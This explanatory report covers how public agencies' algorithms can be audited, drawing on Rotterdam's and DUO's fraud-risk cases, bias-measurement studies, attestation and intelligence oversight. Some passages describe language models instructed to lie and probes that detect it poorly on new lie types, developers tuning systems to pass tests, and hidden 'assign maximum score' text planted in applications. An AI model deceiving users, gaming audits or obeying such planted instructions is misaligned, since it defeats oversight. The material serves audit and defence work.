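A reviewer who has the training data can count the people whose records were used to train the model. With the logs, the reviewer can see what the model and the officials did in real cases, and sometimes how those cases ended. But a benefits agency usually learns the truth only about claims it investigated. If the model gave a fraudulent claim a low risk score, probably nobody investigated it, and the logs will show it as an ordinary payment. Agencies can reduce this problem by investigating some claims at random.

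Agencies often give auditors incomplete data, partly to protect privacy. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated how far this misleads auditors. They trained models to predict who would reoffend among about 25,800 people released on parole in Georgia, and who had public health insurance among about 221,700 people on low incomes in New York. They then measured racial differences in the predictions, first with good audit data and then with worse versions of it.

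Several common defects made the results unreliable:

- Small samples. When the reoffending model was really biased against black people by 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people pointed to bias against white people instead. With 500 people, 25% did.
- Missing inputs. If a single important variable was missing when the auditor queried the model, the audit could understate a large disparity or miss it completely.
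- Gaps in one group's records. Deleting just 1% of the values of the five most important variables, for the disadvantaged group only, moved many estimates outside the range that the full data gave.
- Synthetic data, meaning invented records that imitate real ones. One program for producing them, PrivBayes, made the models look fair however unfair they were.

Simple tables did better. In these, the agency counts how many people in each group the model flagged rightly and wrongly. Zaccour and colleagues found that such tables were enough to measure disparities accurately. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights relied on tables alone when it examined the tax administration's model for detecting childcare benefit fraud. Its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government. With only tables, however, an auditor can examine only the groups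 the agency has counted, and can't investigate what causes a difference.

Some auditors have neither the model nor its outputs. In that position in 2023, La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, built its own copy of the family benefits fund's fraud model and tested it on invented people. Zaccour and colleagues found that copies can work, but in the parole case an auditor would have needed about 160% more data than for an ordinary audit. The auditor also has to know what type of model the agency uses and how its developers set it up, which an agency that refuses all other access is unlikely to volunteer.

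### The case against relying on black-box access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access, which was what outside auditors of the most advanced AI systems mostly had at the time, was insufficient for a rigorous audit. With this access, auditors can try only a small share of possible inputs, and their results depend on which ones they choose. They can't examine parts of a system separately, such as a filter that blocks certain answers. If they find a fault, they learn little about how to fix it.

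They also warned that a developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to pass it without correcting the underlying problem. A model can also satisfy simple statistical tests for discrimination while reasoning in a biased way. They recommended giving auditors white-box access together with documents, code and data, and wanted auditors to state what access they had so that readers could interpret the results.

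These are good arguments about rare failures and deliberate deception. They are weaker for questions about averages, such as whether a model flags one group more often than another, because the answers depend only on the outputs. Casper and colleagues showed that deeper access makes more techniques possible, but didn't measure how much each level improves the answer to a given question.

### How much each level of access helps

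*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, by Goyal, Cen and Ho (25 November 2026), measured how much an auditor can find with different levels of access. Cen had also co-written the 2024 argument for black-box access as a minimum. The researchers replaced the auditor with a neural network, which they call a probe. The probe received what an auditor with a given level of access would see, and gave an answer that the researchers could check. They varied the level of access, the amount of data and the size of the probe, which represented the auditor's computing power.

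| Task | Models audited | Amount of data | Levels of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | Yes-or-no prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers |
| Detect falsified responses | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | The same |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | Text of the reply, word probabilities, then hidden layers |

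A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, here two. The researchers trained their own classifiers on artificial data, and each classifier took five inputs.

#### Fairness gaps

The fairness gap was the difference between the percentage of one group that received a positive prediction and the percentage of another group that did. If a model gives a positive prediction to 50% of one group and 30% of the other, the gap is 20 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues measured how far, on average, the probe's estimates were from the true gap.

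More queries reduced this error by 4 to 10 percentage points for all but the smaller probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points. Greater access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the predictions, and the auditor could already see those at the lowest level of access.

Queries probably mattered so much partly because the probes had so few. Even 100 queries, or 50 per group, is far below the 1,770 per group in the earlier calculation. With 50 per group, if about half of a model's outputs are "yes", subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives an estimate of the gap that is off by about 8 percentage points on average. An auditor with thousands of cases would have even less reason to ask for hidden layers.

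#### Falsified responses

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Similarly, the supplier of a benefits system might hide an embarrassing flag by sending the result for a similar claimant whom the model had cleared. To make the fake look plausible, the researchers chose substitute inputs for which the model gave the opposite answer with similar confidence.

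They measured success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest response. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.50.

Probes given only the predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, however much data or computing power they had, because a "no" looks the same whichever claimant it belongs to. Adding the raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer, which is closest to the input, added 0.05.

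That brings the average to only about 0.69, although it includes settings with very little data. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model. A careless developer would be easier to catch. In an earlier version of the test, the researchers just picked the nearest claimant with the opposite result, whose raw score was usually close to the cut-off, and the scores alone then allowed nearly perfect detection.

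#### Lies

For the third task, the researchers took conversations from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies by language models. A user asked whether a statement was true, for instance that Bishkek is a city. The model had hidden instructions either to be truthful or to deceive the user. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and normally judged that statement correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

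| What the probe had | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |
| 3,000 transcripts, all the hidden layers tested | 0.99 |
| The same probes on new kinds of lie | 0.67 |

Access to one hidden layer thus helped slightly more than having thirty times as many transcripts, and further layers added little. Results varied between models. With a smaller probe and only the reply text, AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, and for Mistral extra data could make up for the lack of access to hidden layers.

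The fall to 0.67 is the most important result for an auditor, who can't know in advance what kind of lie to expect. The new kinds of lie included denying knowledge of an answer after a user announced a harmful purpose, and deliberately picking a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data made most of the probes with hidden layers slightly worse on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for another reason.

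### How far this applies to government systems

The experiments refine the 2024 position by showing that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. They are a weak basis for precise rules about government AI, because the fairness and falsification results come from tiny classifiers trained on invented data. A real fraud model may have hundreds of inputs, missing records and a recently changed threshold. The researchers also trained the probes on more than a thousand similar models for which they knew the correct answers, and no auditor of a single benefits agency has a comparable set.

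The fairness result is still likely to hold in general, because a gap in flag rates is a difference in outputs, whatever the size of the model. The exact improvements, such as 1 to 3 percentage points from greater access, probably won't carry over.

The result on falsified responses also holds in one respect, because an auditor can't tell from a yes or no alone that someone has swapped it. But an auditor of a government system may have simpler ways to catch a swap. An auditor with a working copy of the model can rerun the query and compare the answers, and one with logs can check whether claimants received the decisions the supplier reported. Many government models are decision trees or points tables, which have no hidden layers to inspect.

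Lie detection matters only where an agency uses a language model, for instance to summarise claimants' files. The four models in the experiment are large enough to be realistic for that job, but the lies were artificial. A more common problem for an agency will be a summary that leaves out a payment by mistake, which a lie detector isn't designed to catch. Comparing a sample of summaries with the original files would be more useful and needs no access to the model's internals.

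### The Rotterdam welfare-fraud model

Journalists came close to complete access in Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a trained model to rank about 30,000 people on welfare by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated around 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while investigators searched the homes of others, reportedly looking through laundry and counting toothbrushes.

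The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, and used 315 inputs. These included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The Municipality of Rotterdam rebuilt the model every year with new investigation results, according to its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *reexamining benefit recipients*.

Outside auditors had already warned in 2021 that some of the data could lead to biased results, and that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. That is according to a WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. To measure the bias, someone had to run the model. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining what it needed, as Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, explain:

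| Material | How the journalists got it | What they learned from it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | Freedom-of-information request | The model was 50% better than random selection at finding fraud |
| Source code | The same request | The developers had written a bias test that the city confirmed it hadn't used |
| The trained model | Months of negotiation | How the score changes when one fact about a person changes |
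| Training data | By accident | Young people were almost absent |
| Results of the investigations | The city refused | Nothing |

Rotterdam had refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead. The web file that displayed the charts turned out to contain the real records, without names. The city asked the journalists to delete the records. After consulting lawyers and privacy experts, the journalists decided to keep them until publication.

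In random checks, the city had found some kind of rule-breaking in about 21% of people on welfare. If "50% better" refers to that rate, about three in ten people the model picked had broken a rule. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the city's performance graph, called the model "essentially random guessing". This seems a little harsh, but the benefit was small for such an intrusive system.

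To isolate the effect of gender, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and ran the model on both. It put women in the high-risk group 1.25 times as often as men. When they changed all the variables on language skills in the same way, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be in that group as people with good Dutch.

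The method can also show that a difference has another cause. In the original data, the share of parents in the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share overall. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the high-risk group grew to only 1.09 times its original size. Most of the difference therefore came from other characteristics associated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. The method also produces some unlikely people, such as a man over 60 with a toddler, and the model's scores for them may mean little.

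A reviewer with the same records and unlimited black-box queries could have calculated all of these figures without looking inside the 500 trees, which fits what Goyal and colleagues found about fairness gaps. The model file mainly let the journalists run as many queries as they liked without asking the city.

The training data showed them how few young people the model had learned from, which no query could have revealed. Age affected the score more than any other input, and younger people got higher scores. Yet the data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. With so few examples, the model could easily have picked up a coincidence rather than a real pattern.

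The journalists also repeated their tests on synthetic data, with mostly similar results. But in a simple comparison of men and women, the model flagged men slightly more often in the synthetic data and women more often in the real data. An auditor with only the synthetic data would have named the wrong group as the one flagged more often, the kind of error Zaccour and colleagues warn about.

Even with so much material, the journalists couldn't tell whether the model made more mistakes about women than about men. To find out, they needed the results of the investigations, which the city withheld on privacy grounds. About half of the people in the training data had a fraud label, far above the 21% in random checks, because the data included people whom the city had investigated after tips or in campaigns aimed at particular groups. The fairest test would have used only people chosen at random.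 The city had investigated such people for years, but the journalists couldn't tell which records came from those investigations.

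## Giving reviewers access without publishing the system

Rotterdam withheld the results of its investigations to protect privacy, and suppliers withhold model weights because competitors could copy them. A reviewer can often use such material without taking a copy. At the benefits agency, an auditor could examine the fraud model in a supervised room, submit claims to it over a network, get tables from a statistics office, or check a cryptographic proof about a program without seeing the program. Each arrangement reveals less than the one before and usually lets the auditor answer only a narrower question.

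### Inspection on site

In a supervised inspection, the reviewer visits the agency or its supplier and works on an offline computer that holds the code, weights, settings and claimants' records. Staff check the reviewer's notes and results for personal data and trade secrets before anything leaves the building.

The reviewer can follow up a suspicion immediately, for instance by reading how the program fills in a missing address and then running 10,000 old claims through it to see who is affected. The results are good evidence about the copy on that computer, but they don't show that the agency uses the same copy for real decisions.

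The conditions of the visit also matter. Two days may be ample time to review a points table but far too little for a model with 500 decision trees. A supplier who can see which files the reviewer opens can work out what the reviewer suspects. If agency staff can redact findings as well as names and lines of code, they are in effect editing an audit of their own agency.

A neutral host would avoid some of these problems. Zaccour and colleagues mention a proposal by British digital regulators for a "sandbox" run by a third party, where owners would deposit their algorithms for outsiders to analyse.

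### Queries through an interface

The agency can instead give the reviewer an account on the system. The reviewer submits claims and gets back scores or flags, and a log records every query and answer. The log helps the supplier notice anyone sending huge numbers of queries to copy the model, and it lets the reviewer prove what the system answered.

An interface hides some systems better than others. A points table with three yes-or-no facts has only eight possible combinations of inputs, so eight queries reveal everything it does. A model with hundreds of inputs is much harder to copy, and a cap on queries makes it harder still. But a low cap would also stop the auditor from running the thousands of cases that comparing groups can require.

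The reviewer also needs a full list of the inputs. Zaccour and colleagues removed inputs from their audit data, starting with the least important. Their estimates of racial disparity became unreliable after they removed five to seven inputs for the reoffending model and two or three for the insurance model.

Queries show how the system behind the interface treats submitted cases. A supplier could connect the reviewer's account to a different copy of the system, or give that account special answers. The agency can make this harder by mixing the reviewer's cases into its ordinary traffic.

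The reviewer can also send the agency a program instead of cases. The agency runs the program on the real records and returns only totals. *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) reports that researchers have evaluated recommendation systems this way, and recommends secure environments of this kind as a compromise between privacy and flexibility. The reviewer still has to trust the agency to run the program on complete records.

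### The Dutch student-grant checks

To compare how a system treats different groups, an auditor has to know who belongs to which group, and agencies often don't record this. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, had no data on its students' origins. From 2012 to 2023 it used an algorithm to help check whether students who received the grant for living away from home actually lived away from home. The algorithm was a points table that gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and how far they lived from their parents. Staff then chose by hand whom to investigate, and inspectors visited those students at home.

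In 2023 journalists revealed that DUO had mainly targeted students with a migration background, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*. The consultancy PwC studied the checks using migration statistics for postcode areas, an indirect measure. More precise figures followed in Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study by a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias. The foundation never saw any individual's origin. The work went as follows:

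1. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, linked DUO's records to its own data on where students and their parents were born.
2. It counted students by origin in 1,401 groups, such as everyone in a certain type of education who lived within a kilometre of their parents.
3. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for very small groups.
4. Algorithm Audit compared the mix of origins at each step of the checks.

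In the 2014 figures, a non-European migration background means that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe:

| Step | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk by the algorithm | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Visited at home | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

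The algorithm rated these students high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. They were 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check, which reflects both the algorithm's ratings and the staff's choices. Among students rated high risk, staff selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often, or roughly one in nine against one in fifty. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed most of the disparity.

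The counts also help explain how a table that does not include origin could produce this result. Among students at the lowest vocational levels who lived within a kilometre of their parents, 57.5% had a non-European migration background, compared with 9.5% of university students who lived at least 50 kilometres away.

The figures don't show why the staff's choices added so much. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials and suggested that the work instructions could be responsible, for example by excluding student houses from visits. The figures also can't show whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often, because DUO had checked them far more and its random samples were too small. The findings of misuse are themselves uncertain. DUO could withdraw a grant after a few conversations with neighbours, and it lost a quarter of the court cases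 that students brought, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

The government apologised in March 2024, before these counts existed. The Dutch Ministry of Education (2024) told parliament that May that the bias seemed even stronger than PwC's study had suggested. About 10,000 current and former students were to get money back, which was expected to cost €61 million, according to Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025). The government later set aside another €80 million to pay students up to €2,000 each, Cursor reports.

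DUO is now developing a new way to select students for checks, and the education minister has promised an independent review before DUO starts using it. A state commission wants the government to stop such profiling and check people at random, or check everyone, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. Random checks would also give auditors the unbiased sample they lacked here.

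The audit was more credible because Statistics Netherlands, a trusted statistics office, produced the figures on origin, rather than DUO or the auditors. Statistics Netherlands also published the counts, and Algorithm Audit put its code online, so others can repeat the calculations. But the office relied on DUO's records of whom DUO had scored and visited, so it could not fully guarantee the figures. *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025), by contrast, is an assessment by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions of its own fraud model for advance benefit payments. It may be accurate, but outsiders have to trust the department's figures.

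### Looking for bias without data on origin

In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without the statistics office. They used software that repeatedly split students into groups with similar characteristics to find groups that the algorithm rated high risk unusually often. They set aside a fifth of the data to check that the differences weren't a coincidence.

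For 2014, the software found three groups, in which 3%, 19% and 50% of students had a high-risk rating. Vocational students and students living near their parents were overrepresented in the 50% group. The researchers then used the national counts to estimate what percentage of each group had a non-European migration background, and got 10%, 17% and 41%.

This was a fairly easy test, because the algorithm used only three facts and the software grouped students by the same three. An auditor who read the points table would have learned much the same. The method could be more useful for a model with many inputs, but it can only suggest which groups to investigate. Finding the link with migration background also required data from Statistics Netherlands. Holstege and colleagues say that human experts must still judge whether a difference amounts to unlawful discrimination.

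### How much accuracy privacy costs

Rounding makes little difference to figures for large groups but can distort those for small ones. In 2019, DUO's staff selected 40 students whose risk the algorithm had rated "unknown", and 30 of them (75%) had a non-European migration background. If both counts are rounded, the true share could be from about 57% to 97%.

Differential privacy is a more systematic way to protect people in published tables. The agency adds random noise to each count, so that including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more privacy and more noise. The usual method for simple counts has an average error of 1/ε, which is 2 people when ε is 0.5 and 20 when it is 0.05.

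Suppose the fraud model flags 120 of 2,000 honest claimants born abroad, or 6%. An error of 2 in the number flagged changes that rate by 0.1 percentage points, and an error of 20 changes it by 1 point. In a group of 100 people with 6 flagged, an error of 2 would change the rate from 6% to 4% or 8%.

Zaccour and colleagues measured how often such protected data gave an estimate of racial disparity within the range they got from the full data (its 95% confidence interval). The results cover two models, each in a version with a small disparity and a version with a large one:

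| What the auditor receives | Estimates within the range |
|---|---|
| Tables with noise, ε = 0.5 | 100% |
| Tables with noise, ε = 0.05 | 63% to 99% |
| Real records for a random 30% of people | 64% to 72% |
| Synthetic records, from three programs | 7% or fewer |

The tables covered about 7,750 people for one model and 66,500 for the other. With only 1,000 people, ε had to be about 0.5 or higher for the results to be reliable.

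Estimates from the smaller random samples varied more but still centred on the right value, so an estimate outside the range isn't necessarily misleading. Synthetic records are worse because they tend to hide disparities, and generating more of them doesn't help. They may still be useful for testing an auditor's software before the agency runs it on real records.

Zaccour and colleagues want agencies to publish noisy tables by default, alongside fuller access for auditors, since tables alone don't explain a disparity.

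### Checking that it is the same model

The model an auditor examines may differ from the one the agency uses, either because the agency has retrained it since the audit or because a dishonest supplier provided a fairer version for the audit. Auditors can detect some of these differences with a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

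Before the audit, the agency can compute hashes of its model, code, prompts and settings file and deposit them with the audit office. This commits the agency to those files, because it can't later pass off another file as the original. The auditor hashes the copy under examination and compares the results with the deposited hashes.

A hash doesn't reveal a large model, but it can reveal a simple value. If the agency hashed only its threshold, a whole number from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. The agency should append a long random number to the threshold before hashing it, and disclose that number only to the auditor.

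Matching hashes prove that the auditor has the registered file, but not that the agency uses it for real decisions. To test that, the auditor can rerun past decisions from the logs on the registered copy. If the agency had used another model that scored 5% of cases differently, a random sample of 60 would include at least one mismatch about 95% of the time. This test works well for points tables and decision trees, but less well for language models, which can give different answers to the same question. It also depends on the logs being accurate.

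### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation provides evidence of which program is actually running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that keeps its contents encrypted so that even the computer's operator can't read them. The processor signs a statement about what was loaded into that area.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes using this for public agencies that let a language model help score grant applications. The agency wants to keep the model and its scoring guide secret, so that applicants can't write for the model instead of proposing good research. Applicants and appeal boards want evidence that the agency used the model it said it would. The proposal works like this:

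1. The agency approves a model, a scoring guide, a prompt and the software that runs them. It signs a list of their hashes, called a reference manifest, and publishes it in a log that makes later changes visible.
2. When an application arrives, software outside the secure area hashes the original file. It then removes hidden text, which could contain instructions to the model such as "assign maximum score", records anything suspicious and hashes the cleaned version.
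3. As the secure area starts up, the processor measures what it loads by computing hashes of the software, weights, scoring guide, prompt and security settings. It signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The signed report includes a fresh number from the verifier, so nobody can reuse an old one.
4. An outside verifier, such as an audit authority or the manufacturer's checking service, checks the signature and the fresh number, and compares the measurement with the manifest.
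5. The model scores the application inside the secure area. Before the result leaves, the secure area signs a bundle containing the scores, the hashes, the measurement and the time.
6. The agency stores the bundle in a log that reveals any later change. An auditor or appeal board can check that the approved model ran, that it was given the right application and that nobody altered the scores afterwards.
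7. A human panel receives the scores with the original application, makes the decision and records it separately.

The auditor can do all this without seeing the weights or the scoring guide. But a biased model passes every check as long as it is the approved one. The bundle also can't show whether anyone on the panel read the model's comments, or whether the panel just copied its scores. An auditor would need tests such as planted errors to find that out.

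Some gaps depend on how the agency sets up the system. At the benefits agency, someone could lower the fraud threshold from 80 to 70 without changing the attestation if the threshold were in a settings file that the processor didn't measure. An agency could also score an application five times and keep the result it liked best, unless the log recorded every run. The cleaning software runs outside the secure area, so an auditor would have to repeat that step to confirm that it didn't remove anything important.

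Bicakci would prefer an independent body to maintain the manifest, because an agency that maintains its own has a conflict of interest. Everyone must also trust the chip manufacturer, and researchers continue to find attacks on this kind of hardware. The proposal is a design and includes no performance tests. Bicakci expects the overhead of running a model this way to be manageable, but says agencies should measure it.

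Attestation can also connect an audit to later decisions. Bicakci describes earlier work on "attestable audits", which test a model inside a secure area and sign the results. If an auditor tested the fraud model this way, and later decisions carried the same model hash, claimants would have good evidence that the audited model had scored them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output, without revealing the model or relying on a chip manufacturer. The supplier first publishes a commitment to the weights. It then expresses the model's calculation as a very large set of equations and, for each decision, computes a proof that the committed weights and the claimant's data give the stated score. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, which usually takes far less computing than producing the proof.

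The main obstacle is the computing a supplier needs to produce the proofs. Bicakci judged in April 2026 that proofs were still prohibitively expensive for language models with tens of billions of weights, but gave no cost figure. The time and memory needed depend on the model's design, the length of the text and how the proof system represents numbers. Researchers have produced proofs for some neural networks, and a fraud model made of decision trees is far smaller than a large language model, so proofs may be practical for such a model sooner.

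A valid proof rules out a swapped model or an altered score. It doesn't show whether the claimant's income was entered correctly, whether the model is fair, or what the official did next. In principle, a supplier could also prove a statement about many cases, such as that the committed model flags 6% of the claims in an agreed test file. Someone independent would still have to choose the file, because the supplier could fill it with easy cases.

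### Models that run on a supplier's computers

If the agency sends claims to a model on the supplier's computers, it may have no file to hash. It can look for unannounced updates by submitting the same few hundred test claims every day. A sudden change in the scores suggests an update, though an update that affects only unusual claims could go unnoticed. With a language model, the agency would have to compare many answers, since answers to the same claim can vary without an update.

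Attestation works better here if the supplier agrees to it, because a new model produces a new measurement that no longer matches the manifest. Attestation can also keep the agency's scoring guide hidden from the supplier. Bicakci cites a Microsoft service that runs language models in secure areas and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, software and standing instructions.

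The agency still has to decide what to do when the measurement changes. If it automatically adds each new version to the manifest, attestation records updates that nobody has reviewed. If its contract allows, the agency could keep the old version running until someone has repeated the main tests on the new one.

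## Reviewing AI in intelligence, policing and defence

A reviewer can ask for a supervised inspection or a hash of a model only after learning that the model exists. Intelligence services often keep a model's existence secret, because people who know which data a service searches can try to avoid appearing in it. Journalists can't request the code of a system they have never heard of, and the people it flags seldom complain because they rarely find out. Several countries therefore have specialist review bodies whose members and staff hold security clearances and can examine secret files.

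### Finding a system that nobody has announced

The law can require a service to ask permission before it uses an intrusive power, or to notify the reviewer afterwards. Some reviewers can also search the service's computers themselves.

Two Dutch bodies oversee the intelligence and security services. The TIB, an independent commission, rules in advance on the services' requests to use powers such as hacking. It assessed 4,445 requests in 2024 and more in 2025. The CTIVD, the review committee for the intelligence and security services, checks during and after an operation whether the services follow the rules.

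Advance approval can miss some uses of AI. A commission that approves a hacking operation learns why the service wants the data. A year later, the service may use the same data to train a model. If this needs no new approval, it will be discovered only if a reviewer examines how the service uses data it already has.

### Four review bodies and their access

The CTIVD oversees the AIVD, the Dutch general intelligence service, and its military counterpart, the MIVD. For the *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), CTIVD investigators searched the services' systems directly instead of relying on staff to choose documents. This makes it harder for a service to hide something, although the investigators still have to know what to look for.

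Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, oversees how more than 600 public authorities use powers such as interception, according to a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025). These authorities include the police and the intelligence services. Judicial commissioners approve the use of many of these powers in advance, and inspectors from the commissioner's office (IPCO) later check how they were used. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 obliges the authorities to give the commissioners any documents they require, and access to systems where they need it. Because the same office approves and inspects, inspectors may have to criticise an operation that their own colleagues approved.

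A panel advises the commissioner on technology. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* describes it as a group of six, chaired by the computer scientist Muffy Calder, that draws on academics, former spies and technical experts. Six people can't examine the systems of 600 authorities, so their advice probably matters most when inspectors are deciding what to ask. The commissioner's remit depends on the use of covert powers, so if a police force runs a model on ordinary crime records, the data protection regulator is more likely to be responsible.

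Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can review national security work in any federal department, so it can follow a tool from one agency to another. In October 2025 it told ministers that it was starting a review of how the country's security agencies use and govern AI. The letter, in NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), cites NSIRA's legal right to full and timely access to departments' information. The main exception is cabinet secrets. NSIRA's chair, Marie Deschamps, has written that the agency may request access to systems and may inspect some technical systems independently.

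NSIRA listed the AI review as in progress in December 2025. CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026) describes one tool the review might examine. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service planned a pilot early in 2026 to assess AI for transcribing audio and translating material. A mistranslated sentence could make an innocent person look suspicious, so a reviewer would want to compare some of the translations with the original recordings.

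The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) analyses the government's counterterrorism work and reports on it. It can see agency records, including classified ones, but it needs the Attorney General's help to subpoena anyone outside the government.

| Body | When it reviews | What it can examine | What it can do about a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTIVD (Netherlands) | During and after an operation | The two services' systems, files and staff | Mostly recommend changes; it has binding powers over some matters, such as how long certain data stay in use |
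| IPCO (UK) | Before and after | Documents and systems of authorities that use covert powers | Refuse approval, or report to the prime minister |
| NSIRA (Canada) | Mostly after | Information on national security work in any federal department, except cabinet secrets | Recommend changes |
| PCLOB (US) | Mostly after, with some advice on new proposals | Agency records on counterterrorism, including classified ones | Recommend changes |

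Legal access doesn't guarantee that a body can use it well. In 2025 the CTIVD gained new members, a new director and many new staff, according to its *Jaarverslag 2025*. New staff may bring technical skills, but they need time to learn how the services' systems work.

### A Dutch review of bulk data

The CTIVD completed its report on bulk datasets on 11 June 2026. Bulk datasets are large collections of personal data, sometimes with millions of records, mostly about people whom the services are not investigating and never will. The services get them from informants, foreign partners, commercial sellers and their own hacking operations. The review covered what the services do with the data after collecting them, but not the collection itself, cable interception or sharing with foreign services.

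The CTIVD warns that AI and other automated analysis can make such data both more useful and more intrusive. Suppose, for example, that a service runs a model on the records of a million people, of whom 100 are spies. If the model finds 99 of the spies and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags almost 10,000 innocent people, about a hundred for every spy it finds. It therefore matters a great deal who can see the results and how long the service keeps them.

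The investigators worked in several ways:

1. They searched the services' systems and read internal policies, lists of datasets and rules for making decisions.
2. They examined requests and permissions, along with the notifications that the services must send to the committee.
3. They interviewed the services and asked written questions.
4. They picked a sample of datasets according to risk and followed each through several stages, from preparation onwards, to see whether practice matched the rules.

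#### What the services' own checks caught

Much of the protection depends on the services' own staff. Intelligence team members who acquire a dataset must say whether they suspect it counts as bulk, and a specialist team then classifies it. The CTIVD found that this relied heavily on individual judgment, and that some datasets, mainly older ones at the military service, had not gone through the process. If nobody reports a dataset as bulk, it gets none of the extra protection. A similar problem arises when Dutch ministries rate their own AI as "minimal risk".

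The next step, deciding how tightly to restrict access to a dataset, worked better. The intelligence team proposes a level of restriction, the legal department can amend the proposal, and the minister decides. When the two services separately assessed the same dataset, they proposed the same level. The investigators could follow the reasoning in the great majority of cases.

The committee was less satisfied with how the services decided whether data were publicly available. Data classed as public can face looser restrictions. The services sometimes treated a dataset as public when they could not establish that it was, and in other cases because someone had briefly offered it for sale online. Such data may have been hacked from a company, and the people in them never chose to publish anything. The committee did not consider the services' approach unlawful, but argued that this kind of availability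 is a poor guide to how intrusive the data are.

The most serious findings concerned access. The rules set three levels of access, and the controls were adequate for the lowest. At the two higher levels, several employees had unlawful access to data they were not, or were no longer, permitted to see. The services discovered most of these incidents themselves and reported them to the committee, which is a good sign for their internal checks. But they may have missed others, because their logs made unauthorised use hard to detect.

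The logs show who requested which data, but often not whether that person was entitled to it at the time. Suppose an analyst's team loses permission to use a dataset on 1 March and the analyst searches it on 5 March. By June the analyst has moved to another department and the access rules have changed. A reviewer can find the search in the log, but may be unable to work out which permissions applied on 5 March. It is also hard to tell from the logs whether someone only looked up data or did something more with them. If an employee copied the results into a training set for a model, the log might show only an ordinary search.

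The investigators found no forbidden data in their sample, such as records of people's health, religion or race. Even if 30 datasets chosen at random contained no such data, almost 10% of all datasets could still contain some (at a 95% confidence level). The committee instead chose its sample by risk, which makes the result more reassuring if the committee judged the risks well.

#### What the committee kept secret, and what changed

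The report has no secret version or annex. The CTIVD included every unlawful or careless act it found, and protected the services by describing some of their methods in general terms. Readers learn that employees had unlawful access to restricted data, but not whose data they could see.

The services had begun to make changes before the review ended. They moved some datasets to more suitable systems, improved their records of what they held and drafted new policies. In their July 2026 response, the AIVD and MIVD (2026) said they were building an application that would automatically link access to data to the end date of a permission. That should prevent the analyst in the example from searching on 5 March. The services also promised to log more of what happens in their systems.

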